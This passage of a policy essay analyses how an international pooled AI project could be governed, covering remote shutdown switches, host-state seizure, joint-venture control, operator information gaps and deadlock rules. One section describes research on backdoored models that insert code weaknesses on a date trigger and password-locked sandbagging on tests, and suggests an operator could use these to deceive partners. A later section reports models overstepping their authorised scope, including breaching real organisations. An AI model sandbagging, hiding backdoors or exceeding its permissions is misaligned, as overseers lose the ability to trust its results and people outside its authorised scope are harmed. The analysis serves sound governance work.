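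If a switch relies on a signal from abroad to shut the chips down, the host can defeat it by cutting the cable. The designers could instead make the chips stop unless they receive fresh permission from the founders every week, so that cutting the cable disables the site. The host would then have to break into the chips, which it might manage, but probably not in a week. But if the system that issues permissions failed, every data centre in the project would eventually stop.

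The switches would therefore create new ways to lose the project's work. A foreign intelligence service or criminal group that hacked a switch could halt a training run remotely. A founder might mistake a network failure for a seizure, or threaten a shutdown to get its way in a trade dispute. If each of the nine founders had a 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly stopping the project, the chance of at least one doing so would be nearly 9 per cent a year.

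Requiring several founders to agree would lower the risk of a wrongful shutdown. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines an arrangement in which a set number of key-holders together could remotely disable critical hardware. If a shutdown needed three of the nine founders and their mistakes were independent, the annual chance of a wrongful one would be less than one in 10,000. But allied governments often rely on the same intelligence, so their mistakes might not be independent. Three governments would also take longer to decide than one, giving the host more time to act.

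A foreign switch would threaten a host that came to depend on the site, as the United States would if its hospitals or military used the project's models. In a crisis, the United States might disconnect the switch as a precaution. This would look to the other founders like the start of a seizure, because they had been told to expect one to begin that way. They would then have to decide quickly whether to use their switches while they still could. The danger would be greater in a US–China laboratory, where each government already suspects the other of preparing to break away.

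### Spreading the plants in 1946

American officials considered the same problem just after the Second World War. In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal led the board of consultants that wrote it, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs.

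The consultants assumed that a country might one day seize the plants on its territory. They wanted the authority to distribute the plants so that other countries would have comparable ones within reach and no seizure would give a decisive advantage. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, and the country that did it would still need time to make weapons.

Nobody tested this idea. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding a condition that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its atomic bombs until the new system was working.

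Forethought's plan provides much less balance than the atomic plan's consultants wanted. The eight other founders would together host as much of the project's compute as the United States, but they would have to combine sites in eight countries, while the United States could act alone. If all nine hosted equal shares, any eight would together have eight times the project compute of the ninth. But an equal division would cover only the project's own chips, whereas the atomic plan would have put every dangerous plant under one authority. Spreading the chips more widely would also slow training.

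The other members would also have less warning. The consultants counted on the time a state would need to make bombs after seizing a plant, but a host that found the weights in working memory could use the model the same day. Balanced siting would still help after a seizure, because the other members could train a better model while the stolen one fell behind.

### Nexperia: a plant that neither side could run alone

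In 2025 the Netherlands intervened in Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based chipmaker with factories in two political blocs. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion), according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case*. At the end of September, the Dutch economics ministry froze Nexperia's assets on national security grounds. In October the Enterprise Chamber, a company court in Amsterdam, suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as director and placed the shares with an independent custodian.

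The Dutch government said it wanted to stop Nexperia from moving operations to China, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. The trigger was therefore the owner's ability to move operations out of the country, which Schnitzer found can make a host more likely to expropriate.

The Dutch intervention in Nexperia gave the Netherlands only half of a production line. Nexperia makes silicon wafers in Europe and sends them to China for cutting and packaging, as China Daily describes. China banned exports of the finished chips, and carmakers ran short. Both governments then retreated, and the Netherlands suspended its order in November 2025. The court's measures stayed in force, though, so Wingtech did not regain control.

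In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and upheld its earlier measures (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). A Chinese court responded to Wingtech's complaints in September by freezing 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of Nexperia's assets in China, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026).

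Dutch and Chinese courts have now issued conflicting orders. In November 2026 the Dutch court told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech says the order has no effect there, according to the state-run Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. Nexperia's Dutch arm has also sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units, accusing them of building a separate supply chain. Wingtech puts the claim at $2 billion and denies the allegations.

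The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia plan to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). They deny intending to split the company. Wingtech says the officials offered to let it keep the Chinese operations and a minority stake in the rest, an offer it calls expropriation (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). A court in Dongguan, where Nexperia packages its chips, has barred six respondents from selling Nexperia shares. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 per cent in 2026 by mid-November.

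The Nexperia case shows that a rich country with independent courts may take control of a foreign company's business, and the Netherlands is one of the founding members Forethought proposes. Because Nexperia was a wholly owned subsidiary, the case can't show whether a Dutch stake would have prevented the intervention. China could retaliate effectively because neither half of the production line was much use without the other. A data centre can work alone once it has chips and weights, so a pooled project would lack that protection unless its designers split the model between sites or some members could withhold new chips.

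### Control without a takeover

A host state can get much of what it wants without seizing the data centre. Schnitzer calls a government's gradual capture of an investment's returns "creeping expropriation". This is harder to deter than nationalisation because every state taxes and regulates, and outsiders can't easily tell when a state has gone too far. For AI, the equivalent is control over who may use a model and what the model may do.

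The United States exercised some of that control in 2026, when it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because officials believed they knew of a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Amazon's cloud business appears to have alerted them, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The article predicts that Washington will extend its control through reporting rules, priority access and security requirements, and will take over a developer only in a crisis. It predicts that Beijing will steer its companies in similar ways, because a takeover could drive away the researchers who make a laboratory valuable.

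Foreign members of a pooled project could find it difficult to respond to such measures. An American order delaying a model on safety grounds might be justified, but it might also give American agencies several months of sole use. The members could hardly shut down half of the project's chips over such an ambiguous order. A treaty could require the host to apply the same restrictions to its own agencies, though the other members would have trouble checking that it complied.

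Data centres also face attack from outside the host state. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Spreading a project across several sites makes one attack less likely to stop all its work, but it puts some of those sites closer to armed conflict.

### Making seizure costly to shareholders

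Bostrom proposes to protect AI developers by giving as many people as possible a stake in them. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world, including in rival countries such as China, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. A politician or fund manager who owned shares would lose money if a government seized the company, and might also fear that the seizure would damage property rights in general. Bostrom argues that these rights are better established than any new treaty organisation would be, and that this model could start at once because it is close to present practice.

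The proposal needs the risk of expropriation to be low from the beginning, since investors won't pay much for shares they expect to lose. Bostrom therefore wants the United States, as host, to promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. The company would also place data centres in several other countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word. The power to seize would then serve as protection, because each host country would hold something the others wanted.

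Bostrom concedes that an AGI company could be a more tempting target than a defence contractor, because it might make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame it for lost jobs. He also accepts that the United States might refuse to export its best systems, in which case foreign shareholders would receive dividends from AI that their countries could not use. Dividends would be poor compensation for a government that mainly feared falling behind militarily.

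In the inequality, American shareholders and American taxes raise *V*, the value to the United States of leaving the company alone. Foreign shareholders raise *C*, but only if their governments would retaliate on their behalf. By compensating only its own citizens, a government could weaken the protection that domestic shareholders provide.

Chile's copper mines offer some evidence that broad alliances help. Before the government nationalised the mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built up allies in Chile and abroad, while Anaconda, another American company, had no domestic allies. Eden and colleagues cite a study that found that Kennecott obtained nearly full compensation and Anaconda none. But Kennecott still lost its mines, and money would replace little of what a pooled project's members would lose in a seizure if they had joined to share control of AGI.

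## Who controls the venture: votes, contracts and the operator

A parent company can own most of a joint venture without running it. Its equity entitles it to profits, but the founders can allocate votes differently from equity, and votes settle only the questions that reach the board. Managers make many more decisions day to day. Control also depends on who physically holds the machines, files and passwords. In one venture that the management scholar Peter Killing studied in the early 1980s, a parent with 24 per cent of the shares was the sole manager. A pooled AI project could divide power just as unevenly if its members shared the votes but one company trained the model in buildings that one state guarded.

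### What a contract can't settle

The founders' contract can fix a price for compute or a date for a payment, but it can't list every decision a training run will require five years later. Those decisions fall to whoever has residual control. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on this idea between 1986 and 1990. In their theory, the owner of an asset may use it in any way the contract doesn't rule out and stop others from using it. Ownership affects how the partners share the gains even if they never quarrel, because each knows how well the other would do alone.

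Suppose a laboratory and a partner work together using a data centre. If the laboratory spent 30 on learning to get more out of the centre's chips, their joint work would be worth 50 more. They can't agree on a reward in advance because no court could judge how much the laboratory had learned. They therefore bargain afterwards, and each gets what it could have earned alone plus half of whatever they gain by working together. If the partner owns the data centre, the laboratory can't use its new skill alone. It would get only half of the 50, or 25, which is less than the 30 it would spend, so it doesn't invest. If the laboratory owns the centre, it could gain 40 from the skill without its partner. It would get that 40 plus half of the remaining 10, for a total of 45, so it does invest.

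Joint ownership of the data centre doesn't help, because if each owner needs the other's consent to use it, the laboratory again gets only 25. But the result changes if the improvement becomes part of the asset. Suppose the laboratory improves a model that its partner owns. The partner could dismiss the laboratory and still gain 40 from the better model, so the two would split only the remaining 10, and the laboratory would get 5. Joint ownership of the model would raise that to 25, because neither side could use it without the other. Much AI research ends up in a model's weights, so this is an argument for owning the model jointly even if one member owns the machines.

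All of this depends on the owner's power to exclude others. A company can keep others out of its data centre, but its researchers can resign and take their skills with them. Hart and Moore argue that people who need a machine for their work will tend to defer to whoever owns it. That gives the owner of a large cluster some influence over its researchers, though not much if a competitor offers them as many chips. Owning a model also gives little control once a partner has a copy that it can run without anyone's consent.

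### Rights that depended on a definition

For seven years, the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI left its most important term, AGI, open. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI itself. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a test that a court could hardly apply. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the attempts to make the definition more precise. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems that could earn the early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit was easier to measure, but it reflected commercial success more than the systems' ability.

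In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI still had to make the declaration first. The panel could reject a premature claim, but the announced terms gave it no power to act if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it. Under the same agreement, Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them did not count as research, and Microsoft (2025) announced that it kept its rights to them.

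Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of the technology's progress. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that a person familiar with Microsoft's position described this as giving up exclusivity for certainty. OpenAI also keeps more of the know-how for making future models, because it is winding down the transfer of its research methods, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products.

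Two companies could replace an undefined event with dates because they were mainly dividing money and market access. For the members of a pooled project, the most important issue may be who commands the model once it reaches AGI, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen. The members could tie their rights to more measurable triggers, such as the compute used in training or the results of agreed tests. But the operator, the organisation that trains and runs the model, would normally keep the records and conduct the tests. Unless the other members could check its results, the operator would still decide in practice when their rights changed.

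### Whether one parent should be in charge

If the contract leaves so much open, the founders might do best to let one parent decide. Killing studied 37 ventures, mostly involving North American and Western European companies, and found that those one parent dominated did better than those both parents managed. He judged them by managers' assessments and by whether poor performance had led to closure or a major reorganisation. Two sets of managers who must agree on everything will often act slowly, and each may defend its own parent's interests.

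Later studies conflict. Beamish and Lupton report that Beamish's 1985 research favoured shared control in developing countries, while a 1997 study found that dominant foreign control improved the performance of US–Chinese ventures. Among small and medium-sized Hungarian ventures with Western partners, unequal ownership reduced the chance of survival. Guidice and Cullen, in *A Strong Inference Test of the Effects of Strategic Interdependence*, list studies supporting dominant control, shared control, split control and autonomy for the venture's managers. They also list several that found no direct or consistent link between control and performance.

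Some of the disagreement may come from treating split control as a kind of shared control. Under shared control, both parents help run every function. Under split control, the foreign parent might run engineering while the local one runs sales and hiring, and neither needs the other's approval for routine decisions. In *Split management control and international joint venture performance*, Choi and Beamish (2004) studied joint ventures in Korea and compared these two arrangements with dominance by the foreign or the local parent. Split control performed best, and they found no difference among the other three. They explain this by each parent's control of the activities in which it had an advantage. That is plausible, but their sample came from one country, and parents with clearly different strengths may also have been better matched from the start.

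In *A Dual Parent Perspective on Control and Performance in International Joint Ventures*, Luo, Shenkar and Nyaw (2001) found that majority ownership of joint ventures in China improved performance from the foreign parent's perspective but not from the Chinese parent's. For the Chinese parents, performance was related to control over specific activities, not to overall control. Beamish and Lupton suggest this was because the Chinese partners were more interested in acquiring technology than in running the whole business. Where the parents' goals conflicted, Chinese control was associated with dissatisfaction among foreign parents, but foreign control was not associated with dissatisfaction among Chinese parents.

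Much of this research relies on asking managers whether a venture has met expectations. This is reasonable because few ventures have traded shares or published accounts, and a parent that joined to learn may be content with a low profit. Managers' answers also agree to some extent with objective measures such as survival. A study of 69 American and 89 Canadian ventures found a weaker match with stability, meaning the absence of changes in ownership. But ownership can change after a success, as when one parent buys out the other at a good price. Closures are easier to count, but they capture only some of the poor performers (Hatfield and Pearce, 1998). Killing had to judge whether poor performance had caused a reorganisation, which again depends on opinion.

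Satisfaction surveys are therefore reasonable evidence of whether a parent got what it wanted, but weaker evidence for comparing forms of control, because a manager may rate a venture more generously if his own company runs it.

It is also hard to tell whether control caused the results. In 1994, Aimin Yan and Barbara Gray examined four US–Chinese ventures with equal or nearly equal ownership, and traced the division of control to the parents' bargaining power. A parent got more control if it brought resources the other needed or had good alternatives to the deal. The venture's performance also depended on trust and shared goals. If this is typical, some ventures dominated by one parent may have succeeded because that parent was strong enough to make the business work under almost any arrangement. The four cases can show how this might happen, but they are too few to show how often it does.

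Even firm evidence in favour of a dominant parent would only partly settle who should control a pooled AI project. A project led by one country might train a better model sooner. But its partners would have joined partly to avoid depending on that country, so they could be dissatisfied even if the model performed well. A coalition with many founders faces another difficulty, since Beamish and Lupton review research in which ventures with two partners tended to outperform those with three or more.

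### A dominant manager with a limited term

The partners in Intelsat, a satellite venture, accepted US dominance for a time. In 1962 the US Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to develop a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the system, and COMSAT managed it. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of them. The US share would shrink as other countries joined, but could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

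The allies still had some influence, because on fourteen kinds of important decision the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes beyond its own. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then overrule the Europeans with the votes of the other three allies. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969.

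The 1964 Intelsat agreements were explicitly temporary, and the United States accepted in advance that it would have to negotiate new ones. The new agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the US vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. COMSAT also had to hand over management by 1979. Members had free access to technical information throughout, and outside contractors developed the technology, so the new managers could hire the same kinds of suppliers.

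Forethought draws on this history for its "Intelsat for AGI" proposal. The idea of a temporary manager transfers fairly well in theory, but an AI operator would have more reason than COMSAT to resist the handover. Armed forces had their own satellite systems, so the United States did not give up command of a military asset when it gave up control of Intelsat. COMSAT's position also did not become much more valuable just before it had to leave, whereas an AI operator's might if the project was close to AGI when the operator's term ended. The timetable would also have to be much shorter, since fifteen years under one manager could easily cover the whole period in which control mattered most.

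### When the manager won't leave

A vote to replace a manager has an effect only if the manager gives up the means of running the business. In 2018 the British chip designer Arm sold 51 per cent of its Chinese subsidiary to investors led by the Chinese firm Hopu. Two years later Arm and Hopu agreed to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest, which he denied. The board voted seven to one to dismiss him.

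Wu continued to run the company because he was its registered legal representative and held its seal, which Chinese companies use to authorise official documents. Without the seal, the board struggled to register a successor, and Arm could not simply send in new managers from Britain. The dispute lasted until April 2022, when the Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative. The largest owners agreed and had nearly all the votes on the board, but they needed almost two years and the help of a local authority to remove him.

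The administrator accounts and signing keys that control an AI operator's computers are its equivalent of the seal. The founders can prevent any one executive from holding all of them, and can set up a successor's access in advance. They would find it harder to prepare for a whole management team that refused to leave and had the host state's support. Forethought's divided keys and shutdown switches are meant for that situation, but they can't recover a copy of the weights that the operator has already made. Delay would also do more harm than it did to Arm, because developers can train several generations of models in two years.

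### What the operator knows and the board doesn't

Even if the operator accepts the board's authority, the board still has to know what to ask for. A carmaker's board can count the cars, test one on a track and check how many were returned. The directors of an AI project can test a model too, but it may behave well in every test they think of and badly in some situation that only the operator knows about.

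Researchers have deliberately trained models to change their behaviour in response to a cue. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Other researchers trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the question included a password. An operator could use the first method to put a hidden weakness in a partner's model, and the second to keep a model's test score below the level at which the members would gain new rights.

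Better access makes a model's hidden objectives easier to detect. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams could study the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. This was one experiment with one planted objective, and an operator that wanted to deceive its partners would presumably also tamper with the training records. Still, the result suggests that members who receive only the finished service will have a much weaker basis for their votes than members who can examine how the operator made the model.

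TikTok's American joint venture has a version of this problem. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States or face a ban on the app. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that left it with 19.9 per cent of a new venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX took 15 per cent each, and other investors hold the rest. The venture has a mostly American board, keeps the recommendation algorithm in Oracle's American cloud and is responsible for retraining it on American users' data. But ByteDance developed the algorithm and reportedly licenses it to the venture.

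The new owners hold 80.1 per cent, but they cannot learn from ownership alone what ByteDance's engineers built into the system. Retraining changes what it recommends, and Oracle can inspect the code, but much of the system's behaviour comes from what it has learned, which is not visible in the code. The problem would be harder for Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, because the country whose researchers led the base training would know much more about the other country's version than that country would like.

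Research on ventures in Vietnam suggests that such a gap can itself cause conflict. Barden, Steensma and Lyles (2005), in *The influence of parent control structure on parent conflict*, argue that parents fight less when each one's control matches the proprietary resources it contributes and its ability to monitor the venture. Their data gave this some support, though the small sample limited what they could test. On this view, giving a member more votes won't reassure it if it can't monitor the training.

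The members could place their own engineers in the training team, with the right to read the logs and run tests that the operator hasn't seen. But an engineer with full access to the weights could leave with a working model. The founders can limit this risk by letting the engineers study the weights only on guarded machines inside the project. They can't completely remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because the engineers need to learn a lot about how the operator made the model to find hidden behaviour in it.

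### Splitting the work

Split control did best in Korea, but dividing control by function would be harder in an AI project than in a car venture. The founders might have one member run training, another security and a third deployment (releasing the model to users), but these functions constantly interfere with one another. In a car venture, the people who sell the cars rarely need the engine design changed at short notice.

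Suppose users discover that the model will help them break into hospital computers. The member in charge of deployment must restrict the service and needs the training team to correct the model. The training team needs logs of users' conversations, which the security team may not want to send to another country. A fix may also make the model worse at legitimate security work that one member relies on. If each function answers to a different government, each can obstruct the others by working slowly, and the members have in effect returned to shared control.

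The Korean result also depended on parents that were good at different things. An American and a Chinese laboratory would both bring researchers who can train frontier models, so neither would have an obvious claim to run training. Split control would better suit an alliance whose members have different strengths, but some of the most distinctive contributions, such as Dutch lithography machines, come from suppliers outside the laboratory. Managing those suppliers would give their owners little influence over training.

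A more promising division would separate building the model from approving it. One operator could control research, training and everyday security, while the other members ran the tests and had to consent before any release. The operator could then work without asking permission for each experiment. The testers would need their own staff and a fixed right to computing time, or the operator could withhold both. Choi and Beamish studied a different arrangement, in which the parents ran the activities they were best at, so their findings provide little evidence of how well this one would perform. It would also not cover a model that the operator used internally and never submitted for release, unless the members had to approve internal use as well.

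Formal powers may not be enough even then. Guidice and Cullen found that performance was higher when parents with experience of joint ventures used more informal controls in ventures with which they shared important resources. Informal controls are efforts to build common values and to get people from the different organisations working together. AI researchers already share a professional culture to some extent, which should help. But the finding concerns experienced parents, and no government has experience of jointly running a frontier AI laboratory.

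### An obedient operator and a disobedient model

These arrangements are meant to make the operator do what the owners want. In a car factory that is most of the task, because the product doesn't act on its own. An AI operator must also keep its models within their instructions, and developers increasingly train models to pursue goals over many steps without supervision. In 2026 developers reported several cases of models exceeding their instructions. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

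The company did not want its models to do this in either case. A pooled project with perfectly loyal managers could have the same trouble, and then the division of votes would matter less than whether anyone noticed in time and had the authority to stop the work. Independent testers are more likely to notice than an operator eager to release its model, and even rival owners would share an interest in learning what the testers found. But a board could not fix the problem by dismissing a careless operator, because the new managers would inherit the same model and have to retrain it or stop using it.

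## Deadlock, shifting bargaining power and break-up

A board that learns of a dangerous test result still has to agree on what to do about it. If it can't agree, the outcome depends on the founders' rules for a deadlock, and many joint ventures have few such rules.

Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020) reviews 30 agreements for 50:50 ventures, in which two parents own equal shares. All 30 require both parents' consent to amend the agreement, and nearly all require it for a wide range of business decisions, including budgets and large investments. The table shows how many of the agreements provide a way to proceed when the parents disagree.

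| Provision | Share of 50:50 agreements |
|---|---|
| Senior executives of the parents try to settle the dispute | 80% |
| Binding arbitration | 57% |
| Last year's budget carries over | 30% |
| Buy-out or dissolution after a lasting deadlock | 27% |
| Non-binding mediation | 17% |
| One partner may invest alone | 12% |

The last figure must come from a different sample, because 12 per cent of 30 isn't a whole number. Ankura sells advice on joint ventures, so it has an interest in finding that ordinary contracts fall short. Its review covers only what the agreements contain, not how often the parents deadlocked or whether the clauses helped.

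Equal ownership may be more durable than these figures suggest. Among the 600 largest joint ventures formed since 1990, Ankura found that 50:50 ventures lasted longer on average than those with other ownership structures. Partners that choose equal shares may be better matched to begin with. Some may also stay together because neither parent can end the venture alone, rather than because it is working well.

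*Resolving post-formation challenges in shared IJVs* (Owens, Ramsey and Loane, 2018) examined four 50:50 ventures between British retailers and partners in Taiwan, Turkey and Japan. It found that equal shares and shared management encouraged the partners to trust each other and settle their differences by consensus. Four retail ventures can't show how common this is. The paper also draws on earlier research suggesting that partners try harder to resolve disputes when leaving would be expensive. That motive would be weaker in an AI project whose parents already had copies of the model.

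### What each remedy would do in an AI project

Under most of the agreements, a dispute first goes to more senior people. In a US–China laboratory, the most senior people would be the two presidents. They could settle a disagreement quickly, but they could also leave it unresolved to win concessions on tariffs or Taiwan. Beamish and Lupton advise partners to settle disputes by asking what is best for the venture. This is sensible for companies that share its profits, but a government that suspects the venture of strengthening its rival may not want what is best for the venture.

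Arbitration works between companies because courts enforce the result. Under a 1958 convention, a company that wins an award can ask courts in more than 170 states to enforce it against the loser's assets. No court could make a government stop a training run. In 2016, China rejected a tribunal's ruling for the Philippines over the South China Sea, and the United States refused to comply with a 1986 International Court of Justice ruling for Nicaragua.

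The law constrains allies more than rivals. In 1964 a new British government wanted to cancel the Concorde airliner, but its treaty with France had no exit clause, and ministers feared that France would take Britain to the International Court. They continued with the aircraft, which only two airlines ever bought. Arbitration might therefore be more useful to a coalition like Forethought's than to a US–China laboratory, though in Concorde's case the threat of legal action kept both countries in a poor project.

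One of the 30 agreements called for "baseball" arbitration, in which each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged. An extreme demand is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. This kind of arbitration could settle how many chips each parent gets next year, but it's a poor way to decide whether a model is safe, because the more moderate proposal may still be wrong.

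An aerospace and defence venture that Ankura describes used a narrower arrangement, an independent director whose only power was to decide whether a business opportunity fell within the venture's agreed scope. The founders of an AI project could similarly let an outside expert decide only whether a test result had crossed a danger threshold, and settle beforehand what would follow if it had. They would still have to agree on the threshold while they were on good terms, and the expert would need honest results from the operator.

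A rule that carries over last year's budget keeps a refinery running safely while its owners argue. In an AI project, the same rule could pay for the next stage of a training run that one parent considers dangerous. Because training changes the model, continuing it amounts to siding with the parent that wants to continue. The rule could also leave the project short of money. The projection by Abecassis and colleagues implies that the cost of the leading training run will grow by a factor of about 2.4 each year, so last year's budget would cover only about two-fifths of this year's leading run.

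Letting one partner invest alone is common in oil and gas, where a company that wants to drill an extra well can pay for it, keep the proceeds and bear any losses. Ankura notes that this works only if the partners can separate the investment from the rest of the business and its liabilities don't fall on the partner that stayed out. A member of an AI project could pay this way for a version that worked better in its own language. But a member that trained a stronger general model alone would be running a rival project, probably with methods learned in the joint one, and the other members would share the danger if the model went wrong.

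Forethought's draft treaty allows something close to this on strict terms. A member could train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ calculations if the project approved and the member accepted oversight to verify that the model couldn't automate AI research to any meaningful degree. The oversight requirement would exclude the most dangerous kind of rival project, provided that inspectors could predict this ability before training produced it.

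Some joint ventures avoid deadlock by giving one parent the deciding vote on certain subjects. Shell and the Brazilian company Cosan set up Raízen as equal owners, but Shell had 51 per cent of the votes in the fuel-distribution business and Cosan had 51 per cent in biofuels. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory could give each government the final say over its own fine-tuned version, but the governments would still have to make joint decisions about the base model they both depend on.

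The parents could also take turns breaking deadlocks. In a Middle Eastern chemical venture, the chair has a casting vote on medium-sized spending decisions, and the right to appoint the chair passes between the parents each year. A mistake about a $2 million building project does limited harm, but in an AI project each parent would be tempted to save its most controversial decisions for its own year, and the next chair couldn't undo a release of the model's weights.

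If none of these remedies works, the managers may end up in charge. Ankura found that 61 per cent of the agreements it analysed had no rule for decisions that the contract didn't list. It recommends leaving everyday decisions to the managers, but warns that they can become a third party that plays the owners off against each other. An AI operator would have more room to do this, because it would keep running the computers while the board could not give it instructions.

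### What six months of deadlock would cost

Suppose that when a deadlock begins, the pooled project's best model can do tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the best outside model can do 20-hour tasks. If the outside figure doubles every four months, it will reach about 57 hours after six months (20 × 2^1.5). If the project makes no progress in that time, its four-month lead will become a two-month lag.

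The result depends heavily on the pace. If each doubling took seven months, the outsiders would reach only about 36 hours and the project would still be slightly ahead. At the faster pace, a deadlock as long as the two-year struggle over Arm's Chinese subsidiary would allow six doublings, a 64-fold increase, though nobody can be confident that the trend would last that long.

Most deadlocks wouldn't stop all work, because researchers could continue with small experiments while the board argued about a large training run. If every country capable of frontier training had joined or agreed to stop, there might be no outsider close enough to catch up during a deadlock. In a US–China laboratory, the most dangerous competitors might be the parent governments, since a government that expected the deadlock to last would have a strong reason to start work at home.

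### When a deadlock is a safeguard

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, partly so that it could slow down. He thinks that even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He would have the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it would be far enough ahead to pause. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner.

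On this view, a member's veto over training or deployment makes the project safer, because a reckless majority can't go ahead without the consent of the most cautious members. The argument is strongest when the project has a long lead over its competitors. If a less careful competitor is only weeks behind, the veto may simply let that competitor train or deploy first.

Someone who mainly fears falling behind would want a training run to continue unless enough members vote to stop it, while someone who mainly fears the model could be dangerous would want it to stop unless enough vote to continue. If overriding the default takes a two-thirds majority, a vote of 55 per cent to continue and 45 per cent to stop keeps the run going under the first default and ends it under the second.

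If the project stops by default when its members deadlock, every member with a veto gains bargaining power. A member could refuse consent until it received more chips or a concession unrelated to AI, and the others couldn't easily tell a feigned safety concern from a real one. Stopping everything would also be dangerous, since the project would still have to repair security flaws and guard the weights.

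The founders could set a separate default for each kind of decision. Without fresh consent, a large training run would pause at its next checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), and a new model would stay unreleased. Security work, salaries and existing services would continue. A dispute about a model already in use would need a different rule, because members might discover the danger only after release. The founders could let a small minority suspend the service for 30 days, after which it would resume unless a larger group voted to extend the suspension. That would give testers time to examine the model and limit how long one government could block the others.

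### Who could block a decision in "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and could make ordinary decisions alone, so those couldn't end in deadlock. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else would have only 48 per cent. Any four founders could also block one. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, four of them could do so with 7.5 per cent of the equity.

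The required two-thirds of votes could also be difficult to reach. If all the equity carries votes, the founders together have 67 per cent, barely more than the 66.7 per cent they need. Unless some other shareholders voted in favour, a founder as small as New Zealand, with about 1.9 per cent, could defeat a proposal that the other eight supported.

However, companies that bought part of the 23 per cent of equity for sale would get no votes, and the project would sell these shares in stages, so many would have no owner at first. If none of the 23 per cent carries votes and the members count only voting shares, the United States has 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and meets the two-thirds requirement by itself. The only remaining restraint would be the need for five other founders to agree, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that condition. Other countries would have to buy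 slightly more than 1 per cent of the equity to bring the American share of the votes below two-thirds. MacAskill gives that share as 52 per cent, so he probably didn't intend this result.

The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. It includes choosing the company that develops the models, limiting what values they may have, deploying them, releasing their weights and enforcing the treaty, but not starting or stopping a training run. Four founders could therefore block a model's deployment to users while the United States voted to continue training it and used it inside the project. The treaty does require members to adopt, with two-thirds of the votes, a responsible scaling policy, which is a set of safety rules that become stricter as models become more capable. The draft has no fallback if they can't agree on one.

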